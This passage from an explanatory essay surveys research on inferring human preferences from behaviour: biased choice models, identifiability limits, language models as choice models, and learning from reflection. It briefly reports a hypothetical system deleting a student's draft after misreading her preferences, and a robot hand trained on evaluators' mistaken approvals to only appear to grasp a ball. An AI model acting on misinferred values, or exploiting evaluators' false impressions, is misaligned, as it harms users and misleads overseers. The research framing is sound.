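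False beliefs are the other cause they modelled. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have set out for noodles without knowing that, rather than to avoid doughnuts. Their program therefore jointly infers what the walker values, what she believes, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. It produces a range of explanations in which these factors are correlated. For example, a strong belief that the noodle shop is open goes with a liking for noodles.

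To check the results, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. When 120 participants knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her favour the cafe before, they rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Participants without that background rated explanations based on false beliefs or simple tastes higher, as did the program. In one case, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the vegetarian cafe once. The program put the probability that she preferred the cafe at 0.59, and 54% of 50 participants agreed that she did. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts, because she had chosen them more often.

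The match is encouraging but not very strong evidence. The margin of error on the 54% was seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The walkers were also invented, so the comparison tests whether the program's inferences match people's, not whether either are true of any real person. Still, Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, describes a follow-up paper by the same group, which showed that a method that ignores mistakes and assumes optimal choices can make arbitrarily bad errors.

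Anyone using a richer choice model also has to decide, on the person's behalf, which motives reflect what that person really wants. Evans and colleagues count the undiscounted values as the walker's real preferences and treat the pull of the moment as a distortion. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, quotes Evans on someone who has promised to clean the house and goes to a friend's party instead: "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Evans thought that behaviour alone often could not answer this. In Ana's case the app helps answer it, because she chose it for her evenings at a time when no video was in front of her.

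### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, and a wrong guess about which one is at work can lead to odd conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that looked for steep discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might delete the draft so that the student has more to write.

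One method is to learn people's biases from their behaviour instead of listing them in advance. A neural network takes in a map and a set of rewards and predicts the moves a person would make. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the observed moves, including the mistakes. The system then holds the network fixed and adjusts the rewards on new maps until the predicted moves match the person's actual moves there.

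Data alone are not enough for this, because a different combination of rewards and biases can always explain the same moves. So Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They admit that this is a strong assumption, since people have habits specific to one kind of task. They also needed either to know the rewards for some tasks already or to assume that the person is close to optimal. For Ana, the tasks with known rewards might be catching trains she has booked. If she leaves ten minutes late for every train, the assistant can learn that she underestimates how long things take. Applying this to her bedtime assumes that she misjudges it in the same way.

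The experiments used simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some agents planned perfectly and others had one of five biases, and each type also had a noisy version. The score was the percentage of the available reward that a planner could collect using the inferred rewards. On average, the learned network scored 89.5% when it had trained on tasks with known rewards, and 86.4% when it started from near-optimal planning. Assuming that the agents were noisily rational gave a score of 79.7%, and assuming that they were perfect gave 67.0%. With neither known rewards nor the near-optimal start, the learned network scored 2.6%.

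So learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the network planned imperfectly, which lost much of the benefit. For walkers who planned perfectly, it scored about 87%, while an exact planning algorithm in its place scored 98%. The exact algorithm did nearly as well on most of the biased walkers, even though its assumptions about how they planned were wrong, but its score fell to 8.7% on walkers whose only fault was noise. High scores are also easier to get in these worlds, because a planner that finds the single best square can stay there and needs little other information about the rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that systems would need a middle way between learning biases from scratch and building in the known ones.

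### People who are still finding out what they like

So far we have assumed that a person knows her own reward function, even when she fails to act on it, but often she doesn't know it. For example, someone new to a streaming service may watch comedies, westerns and documentaries for a month before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. A system that treated her choices in that month as showing what she likes best would be wrong.

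Giles and Chan measured how much harm this can do. In a simulated grid world with 25 candidate reward functions, each candidate began with a probability of 4%. When the simulated person was still learning but the system modelled her as if she were not, the true candidate's probability barely rose above 4% after 181 walks. A system that modelled her as learning, but was wrong about how she learned, usually did much better. For one kind of learner, it gave the true candidate a probability of at least 20% over most of the range of wrong settings they tried.

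A learner's choices can also reveal more about her preferences than an expert's. If two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random, someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A beginner who likes bananas and gets one will tend to press the same button again, mistakenly believing that it is more likely to produce another, and this reveals her preference.

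Other mistakes can help in the same way. *Human irrationality* (2021) shows this with a walker near a dangerous hole that has two rewards beyond it. A rational walker keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, while an overoptimistic one takes the risk and heads for her favourite. Close decisions are informative even when people choose well. If rain is certain, everybody takes an umbrella, but at a 30% chance the decision depends on how much someone minds getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a general result along these lines for yes-or-no decisions, including those made by people who do not choose optimally.

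How much an observer can learn from a learner depends on how the learner learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward she has missed by not making the best choice from the start. To find her favourite, an observer need only predict that she most likes whatever she chose last time. If rewards run from zero to one, the total reward lost by following this rule is at most one unit more than her own regret.

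The observer can only count on learning a viewer's favourite. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or she may like every genre equally, and she has no regret in either case. Her record therefore doesn't help an assistant choose for her when there are no thrillers left.

Her preferences are easier to infer if her choices settle into the noisily rational pattern, because she then sometimes picks her second and third favourites, and how often she picks them shows how much she likes them. If she ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, then thrillers are worth 0.69 more to her than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved limits on the error of this method, which depend on how fast she learns and how often she tries even her least favourite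 options. They also note that the pattern is not a realistic account of limited human thinking, since a perfectly noisily rational person would need perfect estimates of every option's value. The method also requires a known β and assumes that experience leads her to one fixed set of preferences. That assumption is plausible for films, but Ana's two possible Sundays suggest that it may fail for how she wants to live.

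### From one value to another

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the observation that people care about far more than their choices will ever show. The more a system can do, the more of these unshown values it needs to know, and the paper proposes inferring them from other values. For example, nobody has ever seen Ana deal with a scorpion in her bedroom, but a stranger could say with great confidence that she would rather not have one, because she presumably values her health and scorpions threaten it.

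The value of an outcome to a person is then its worth in itself plus the difference she believes it makes to other things she cares about. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination, flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 10 to her, although she places no value on the injection itself. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

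Ordinary IRL can miss this structure. After observing Miriam, it may assign a high reward to being vaccinated, which would give it no basis for concluding that she would also like to avoid a colleague with flu. The same error could occur with Ana's app. A system might reward having the app and install three more, when recognising that Ana uses it to help her sleep might have led it to dim the lights.

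de Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when a value rests on a false belief, as with someone who smokes only because she thinks it harmless. For considered aims the answer is fairly clear, because they depend on what she would want if she knew the facts. The harder part is practical. The assistant has to know which of her beliefs support which of her values, and a record of choices shows neither directly.

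### Language models as models of choice

In most of the work above, a researcher wrote the list of candidate aims and the choice model for a small grid. Language models are another possible source of both, since they have been trained on a large amount of text about why people do things.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) used a language model to propose 20 candidate accounts of what a diner likes and to estimate how likely each move would be under each account. They then applied Bayes' rule outside the model. In their test, the diner walks away from an open Chinese restaurant until a Japanese one comes into view, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The sensible reading is that she likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The combined system gave that account a probability of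 48.4%. The same model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly, less than the 5% an even spread would give. Two other prompting methods assigned a rising probability to her preferring Chinese food, because that was what she ended up eating. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a current one may need less help with the arithmetic, but keeping the steps separate also lets a person see what is missing from the list of accounts.

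Language models can also suggest which features of a choice matter. A student who picks Brown over Penn State probably wanted small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet, but a standard preference model treats both explanations as equally likely. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list plausible reasons for choosing one option over another, reduced them to ten dimensions such as privacy or emotional depth, and fitted each participant's preferences on those dimensions alone. With 20 choices per person, this method predicted further choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points on moral dilemmas and 6.8 on films.

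Participants in some groups could also see the system's inferences in plain words and correct them, which improved its predictions on dilemmas. On films, letting people accept or delete each inference did not improve the predictions, but participants still preferred the resulting description of their tastes. Approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate, which is a problem for any assistant that checks its estimate by showing it to the user.

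Using a language model as the choice model itself is harder. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in thousands of gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays most on average, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o came closer to what people had done when it was asked to predict the choices of monkeys instead. Yet when models inferred a person's tastes from her choices, their answers agreed almost perfectly with those of human judges, because people also assume that others are more rational than they really are. This weakens human judgement as a standard for the inference stage, including the human judgements that Evans and colleagues used.

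Those models date from 2024, but The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that models from 2025 made the same error in a number-guessing game. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with people on risky choices. Models trained to reason tended to behave rationally, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Training for mathematical reasoning seemed to be a key cause of the difference. Being more like people is not always an advantage. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes models that misjudge rare events much as people do, and suggests that they may pick up such habits even from scientific papers that describe them as errors.

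*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a tension between wanting models that simulate people, including their emotional biases, and wanting models that reason well. Bayesian IRL eases this tension by separating the choice model, which should reproduce Ana's mistakes, from the planner, which should act on the results without repeating them. An assistant that uses one rational model for both will interpret her late nights as good decisions.

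Another approach is to train a model directly on human choices. In 2024 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that they fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behaviour better than both the original Llama and existing cognitive models, including on some tasks it had not seen. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) finds that much smaller models can predict choices in familiar experiments about as well, and that larger size helps mainly with generalising to new experiments.

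Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling the thinking behind it. This matters a great deal for the inference stage, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of a choice given what the person values, which a plain forecast of the choice doesn't provide. A perfect forecast that Ana will stay up on 80% of nights fits "prefers staying up" and "prefers sleep but gives in" equally well. Centaur's data may still be useful here. In many laboratory games, researchers know what the participants were trying to win, so those choices resemble the known tasks that Shah and colleagues needed. But using them again relies on the doubtful assumption that people make the same mistakes in a laboratory game as they do when deciding whether to stay up late.

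### When she knows it is watching

All these methods treat Ana as if she were unobserved, but she knows that the assistant learns from what she does. The two-phase assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why this knowledge gives her a reason to behave differently.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She knows θ, but the robot starts out thinking every value is equally likely. In the learning phase, she makes two items while the robot watches. In the deployment phase, the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

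Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If it sees two staples, it learns only that θ lies between 0 and 1/3, and the average of that range is 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot does best in the deployment phase by acting as if θ equalled this average. At θ = 1/6, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so it makes staples. The average is enough because the robot will get no more evidence and therefore gains nothing by keeping its options open. They also proved that the best joint plan for person and robot needs to track only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, which makes planning much easier than in most games where two players know different things.

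If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples whenever θ is below one half, since staples are then worth more to her. If the robot expects this, it will respond to two staples by making 90 more, for a total worth 92(1 − θ) to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot will conclude that she values them equally and make 50 of each, for a total worth 51. One of each is therefore better when 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, which means θ is above 41/92. The same reasoning for paperclips gives an upper limit of 51/92.

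At θ = 0.49, she gives up 0.02 by making a paperclip that she slightly doesn't want, and gains 4.1 from what the robot does after learning from her choice. Many IRL methods assume that people act as though no one were learning from them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove that such behaviour is not always a person's best reply, even to a robot that expects it. They advise designers to expect experienced users to teach.

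They then tested the idea in simulation, on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. A simulated person first steered the robot around, and the robot then started from a random place and acted on what it had learned. In one version, the person went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. In the other, she took a path that also showed it the other good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward settings, the teaching path did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors, the difference between its behaviour and the ideal, and the distance between its estimate and the true rewards.

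A further experiment varied how competent the robot expected its teacher to be. The robot did best when it expected moderate noise in the teacher's behaviour. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different reward functions would produce exactly the same path, so the demonstration can't show which one is the teacher's. An assistant watching Ana has the same reason not to assume that she always does what is best for her, whether or not she does.

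The simulated teacher had two advantages over Ana. It was programmed with exactly how the robot would interpret each step, whereas Ana would have to guess. If she went to bed at ten for a week to make a point, the assistant might take it for her ordinary behaviour and conclude that she finds it easy. The simulated teacher also had its own θ from the start. Ana can demonstrate only what she currently believes she wants, and she has not made up her mind about her evenings.

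## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Suppose the assistant had a perfect record of Ana's behaviour, covering every choice she would make in every situation, including what she would say if asked. It could predict her without error, but it still would not know what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

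### Three explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, so it contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. An observer sees only her policy and has to infer both parts from it.

At half past eleven, Ana watches another video. Three very different splits predict this equally well.

| Split | Value of the video | Value of sleep | Planner | Ana's choice |
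|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | takes the option with the higher value | watches |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | takes the option with the lower value | watches |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | watches, whatever the values are | watches |

The assistant should queue another video under the rational split and stop the videos under the anti-rational one. Under the indifferent split, it doesn't matter which it does.

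Observing Ana in more situations does not help. If she plans at breakfast to go to bed early, the rational split can give a 1 to making that plan, a 1 to watching the video at half past eleven, and a 1 to everything else she does. The anti-rational split reverses all the signs, and the indifferent one adds another habit. More generally, any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what Ana does. That pair matches her behaviour, so her behaviour rules out no reward function.

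All three pairs in the table are among the simplest explanations of Ana's behaviour, so preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way around such results in machine learning, gives little reason to choose one over the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Running the planner on the reward function produces Ana's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three pairs are only slightly longer than that program. The rational pair, for example, needs only the program for her policy, a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action it outputs and 0 to the rest, and another line that picks the action with the highest reward.

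The same trick works on the sensible split between rewards and planner, whatever it is. We can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse them back before it chooses. This adds a line or two and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so we cannot tell what Ana wants from its exact opposite by preferring the simpler explanation.

The argument assumes a programming language in which such small operations are short. Somebody could design a language that writes the sensible split as a single character, but only if they already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, without proving it, that the sensible split is a good deal more complex than those in the table. It would have to specify the size of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify which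 choices are mistakes, which is disputed. When Slovic and Tversky put Allais's problem to people in 1974, the participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If this conjecture is right, simplicity favours the wrong answers, and even if it is wrong, the sensible split is still only about as simple as its opposite.

A wrong guess about what a person wants can lose a lot of reward. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. An assistant that always plays the video loses 2 if the video is worth −1 and sleep is worth 1, and one that always stops it loses 2 in the reverse case. Tossing a coin loses 1 on average in both cases, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general result from Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a system does, there is some reward function under which it loses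 at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

### What stays open when the choice model is right

Even with the correct choice model, several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which ones remain after unlimited data. For a noisily rational person, two kinds of change to the reward function have no effect on behaviour.

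Two reward functions can lead to the same choices if they spread reward differently over chance outcomes but have the same average. Suppose the next video is equally likely to be funny or dull. Ana may value every video at 4, or a funny one at 8 and a dull one at 0. Either way, a video is worth 4 to her on average, so she makes the same choices.

The other kind moves reward through time, like a loan. Suppose Ana discounts by a tenth per day, so that tomorrow's rewards count for 0.9 of their value. Add 9 to going to bed and subtract 10 from getting up the next day. Since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, no plan becomes better or worse. In general, one can choose any number Φ(*s*) for each situation *s*, and add

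γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 here). Over a long sequence of steps the additions cancel, apart from a starting term that is the same for every plan. Economists met this problem too, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002 as well as to later work in machine learning.

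This remaining ambiguity doesn't affect which policy to choose while circumstances stay the same. All the reward functions that fit a noisily rational person rank every policy in the same order, and that ranking is enough to make the choice. A person who never makes mistakes, like the viewer who watches nothing but thrillers, usually reveals only which policies are best.

The harm comes when circumstances change. Suppose the streaming service gets worse, and nine videos out of ten are now dull. If every video is worth 4 to Ana, the next one is still worth 4. If a funny video is worth 8 and a dull one 0, the next one is worth only 0.8 on average. An early night is worth 3, so she should watch in the first case and sleep in the second. Her behaviour before the change doesn't show which case applies to her.

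Even a tiny change can matter, because the reward functions that fit Ana's behaviour include some extreme ones. Values of 1,004 for a funny video and −996 for a dull one also average 4. If the share of funny videos then falls from 50% to 49%, the average falls to −16. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change in what actions lead to, however small, some of the reward functions that fit are as far apart as their measure of distance allows. This is a worst case. Hardly anyone minds a dull video that much, and limiting how extreme values can be would rule out the example, but that limit would come from common sense about people rather than from Ana's behaviour.

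They proved the same result for any change in discounting. If the assistant uses a discount factor of 0.99 where Ana used 0.9, the loan no longer cancels: 9 − 0.99 × 10 = −0.9, and a loan a hundred times larger would leave −90. This is awkward for anyone who wants to serve considered aims, because an assistant that learns from an impatient Ana and then plans patiently for her makes this kind of change. They assume in their theorems that people discount at a steady rate, and leave hyperbolic discounting to future work.

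People often want a reward function because circumstances will change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that there was little history from which to predict the effects of a lower tax. Economists estimated what Danish drivers wanted under the existing tax and used the estimate to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Simulations like these depend on assumptions that select one reward function from all those that fit the observed behaviour.

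### When the choice model is wrong

Real choice models are always somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors they can tolerate. According to Skalse and Abate, a model that assumes perfect choice can tolerate none. The noisily rational model still ranks every policy correctly if it is wrong only about how noisy the person's choices are. If the system needs only the best policy, the model can tolerate any pattern of mistakes, provided that in every situation the person might take any of the actions and is most likely to take the best one.

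That condition is generous, but Ana stays up on eight nights out of ten, so she fails it if she would choose sleep on reflection. Observing more such evenings would only make the assistant more confident of the wrong answer, as in the 4,096-to-1 calculation.

Errors about discounting, or about what actions lead to, are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate could not rule out that even a very small error of this kind leads to a learned reward function almost unrelated to the true one. This holds for all the common choice models and probably for most new ones. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as bad. If Ana chooses the video 50.1% of the time, she seems to prefer it, and at 49.9% she seems to prefer sleep. The two inferred reward functions are exact opposites, apart from their size. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof of this relies on people who barely care either way,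 and such people may be rare.

An even split does not always mean that people barely care, though. Comparisons between a chatbot's answers can also be hard because the important difference is hidden, as Xing (2026) points out in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Raters may divide evenly between a sound answer and a fluent one with a serious flaw that takes an hour to find. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

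default + attention × difference in value

where the default covers such things as a liking for whichever answer comes first. An observer who sees only the choices cannot separate the three quantities. Any set of values will fit, given suitable defaults.

One of Xing's examples has three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are obvious when it is compared with B but hard to see when it is compared with A. The majority is right about each pair, but the standard method, which fits a single score to each answer, ranks B above A because B's large margin over C raises its score. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, contain cycles that no set of scores can reproduce and that are too large to be due to chance. Uneven attention would explain them, but disagreement between voters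 could also produce cycles.

A person may also misjudge how her own choices turned out. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed chance of success. If she counts half of her failures as successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time looks to her like one that succeeds 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). She then behaves exactly like an accurate user whose option does succeed 70% of the time, so an observer that sees only her choices can do no better than guess which user it is watching. The paper's proof covers biases that stay fixed. Whether the same is true of confirmation bias, which grows as the user becomes more confident, is still an open question.

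### Options she never noticed

A choice is evidence of what a person wants only when compared with what they could have chosen instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and does not notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

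In simulations where the robot was wrong about which options a person had, people demonstrated routes through grid worlds that contained lava. The typical loss was zero, because the mistake rarely shifted the robot's beliefs enough to change its route. If the person would choose the same route from the robot's list of options as from her own, swapping the two lists turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

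The worst results came when the best route was on the robot's list but not on the person's, and her list also had routes that the robot's didn't. In extreme cases, her choice can look like the worst available way to get what she wants, so the robot learns the opposite. An ordinary misunderstanding can cause serious errors. In one test, the person took "goal" to mean the place where the route must end, so she demonstrated a long route to it that crossed lava. The robot assumed that she had considered and rejected a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava completely.

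If Ana's screen showed only hour-long episodes, an assistant that treats her as having turned down a ten-minute one will overestimate how much she likes long episodes. A record of what was on the screen helps, but it doesn't show for certain what she noticed.

### Judging from a false picture

People's ratings sometimes reflect mistaken beliefs about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so the evaluators approved and the system learned the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose treating each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened. The approvals then correctly count as evidence that the evaluators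 like grasping.

In one worked example, a reviewer judges computer code on security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She rates four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because she never notices a vulnerability, her opinion of them doesn't affect her ratings, so a reward function that assigns positive reward to vulnerabilities fits those ratings perfectly.

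A fifth piece of code resolves the ambiguity if she spots a vulnerability in it. Suppose she rates it −4, and gives 1 to the piece whose vulnerability she missed, which otherwise looks the same to her. A vulnerability must be worth −5 to her, and the system can apply that value to the vulnerability she missed. More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the cases, as she understood them, cover every combination of features that can occur. But the system has to know what she believed about each case, and this version of the theory also assumes that her rating is a weighted sum of the features.

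### Counting the future twice

Suppose the assistant suggests that Ana leave her phone in the kitchen at ten, and she rates the idea 5. Moving the phone is a small nuisance, worth −1, but she expects it to lead to a rested morning, worth 6. If the assistant records 5 as the reward for moving the phone and then adds 6 for the morning, it counts the morning twice. It will also recommend moving the phone on a night when she has to stay up for a call.

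The same confusion can arise when the assistant learns from what she does. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the reward functions that fit a given noisily rational policy. Leaving out its time steps, it is

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + ν(*s*) − γ E[ν(*s*′)]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the chance that she takes action *a* in situation *s*, and E is the average over the situations *s*′ that may follow. The function ν gives the value of what lies ahead in each situation, and the observer may choose it freely. With the simplest choice, zero everywhere, the rewards for someone who stays up on 80% of nights are log 0.8, or −0.22, for the video and log 0.2, or −1.61, for bed.

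These two numbers reproduce Ana's behaviour perfectly, but they include everything she expects of the morning in the value of the choice itself. If she gets a job that lets her sleep until ten, staying up will have much milder consequences, but the numbers will not change.

The mistake is harmless if the assistant treats each number as the value of a step and its consequences, and picks the highest. It causes problems when the assistant adds up these numbers over a longer plan, or when the consequences change. Asking Ana to rate the evening and the morning separately should help, if she can separate them.

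### Assumptions stated in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these from behaviour. People seem to have many such assumptions, since we judge when our friends are acting against their own wishes and often agree about it. By their theorem, these judgements must rely on shared assumptions that we did not get just by watching.

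Even modest assumptions help a lot in working out what Ana wants. If people mostly move towards what they want, we can rule out the anti-rational split. If regret the next morning usually marks a mistake, her regrets are evidence that she wants to sleep.

Only this reply answers the theorem directly, because the others take some assumption of this kind for granted. Asking Ana what she wants does not avoid the problem, because speaking is also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational Ana would say that she wanted sleep when she wanted the opposite. Her words are evidence only if the assistant assumes that she usually means what she says. That assumption is very reasonable, but it has to be based on something other than her behaviour.

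Assumptions can also reduce the ambiguity that remains when the model of how a person chooses is correct. Lang and Forré give the example of a child whose enjoyment of a story depends on four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out how much she values each feature. Three would be enough if we knew that children dislike moral lessons exactly as much as they like scariness. *Efficient Reward Identification* uses more general assumptions, such as that only a few things carry any reward. But if an assumption like this is false, the system will confidently learn the wrong reward function.

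### More evidence and more hypotheses

Combining several kinds of evidence is the best way to reduce the remaining ambiguity. Watching Ana both when most videos are funny and when most are dull would show whether she values them all at 4. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues that observing a person in several environments can narrow down the reward function. Evidence about how someone decides can also help. Xing showed, with data from a perceptual task, that response times and eye movements carry information that the choices alone do not.

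Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob and think she will lose. If we could read her thinking as a program, we might find that she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above half, or that she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below half. This would tell us which explanation is right if we knew what each part of the program represented, but we don't have that information for the parts of a brain.

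An observer can also run experiments. Biechy and colleagues propose making the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. A user who sees the failures accurately will give the option up, while one with strong confirmation bias will explain them away and keep choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough and the run of failures is long enough, the observer can tell the two apart from her next choice with as little error as desired. The test can fail to detect fixed biases. For example, a user who overlooks some successes but sees every failure reacts to the run just as an unbiased user would. The test is also unpleasant, because it deliberately gives people bad outcomes in order to learn about them.

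When the choice model is wrong, the system needs more hypotheses as well as more data, as it did to learn anything from Ana's lock-out app. Lang and Forré propose modelling an evaluator's beliefs broadly enough to be certain of including the true account, perhaps using the internal features of a large AI model. They proved that if such a model leaves no ambiguity, the system will infer the right values even without knowing which account is true. But a broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one would, so widening the hypotheses increases the need for other evidence. If we allow every possible planner, the ambiguity between the three splits returns.

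### Acting on an incomplete answer

The assistant may not need to find the right reward function if it can do reasonably well under all those that fit the person's behaviour. When nine videos out of ten are dull, the next video is worth 4 or 0.8 to Ana, depending on which reward function is right, and an early night is worth 3 under both. Suggesting sleep leaves her at most 1 worse off, while playing the video could leave her 2.2 worse off, so a cautious assistant suggests sleep. Skalse and Abate recommend considering methods that plan conservatively in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a related aim for future work, learning reward functions that would still lead to desired behaviour in a different environment.

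Caution limits the harm from remaining ambiguity, but it cannot replace normative assumptions. If both a reward function and its exact opposite remain possible, whatever is good under one is equally bad under the other, and even the most cautious assistant can do no better than toss a coin. Caution also gives little protection if a wrong choice model has excluded the true reward function.

A more practical reply is that most systems do not need a complete account of anyone's values. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps. There, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a 360-million-parameter model to learn travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of routes worldwide by 16–24%. The system has to rank only a few routes, on roads that change little from day to day, and most of the time travellers probably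 take routes they would endorse on reflection. These are close to the conditions under which Skalse and Abate found the noisily rational model reliable.

Good results on a narrow task don't show that a system has learned what is good for people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training chat models on human ratings can produce useful behaviour, but that the learned reward does not measure welfare without further assumptions about what it represents. If Ana's assistant only chooses which comedy to play next, her past choices may well be enough. But if it decides when to stop the videos, which seems an equally small task, her usual choice may be the one she would change on reflection.

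## Asking people to reflect, and learning from their answers

If Ana's usual choice at half past eleven is one she would change on reflection, the assistant can ask her to reflect and learn from her answers. On a quiet Sunday it might show her a few recent evenings, point out what she gained and lost in each, and ask which she would like more of and why. It then fits a reward function to her answers and uses it to judge evenings she never discussed. The assistant has to take her at her word and assume that what she says on Sunday is closer to her considered aims than what she does at night.

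### Long sessions and good evenings

Asking Ana takes up her time, unlike watching her, so the assistant needs a reason to ask. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate one in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, a viewer has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each video, there is a probability *p* that the impulsive self starts another one straight away. The forward-looking self can stop only when that doesn't happen. It enjoys the videos until it has had enough, and *q* is the chance after each video that it still wants more. A video it enjoys is worth *v* on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth *W*. If she opens the service at all, the expected net value and length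 of a session are

value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The term 1/(1 − *q*) is the number of videos she wants, and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1 for Ana.

| Videos on offer | Wanted | Unwanted | Session length | Net value |
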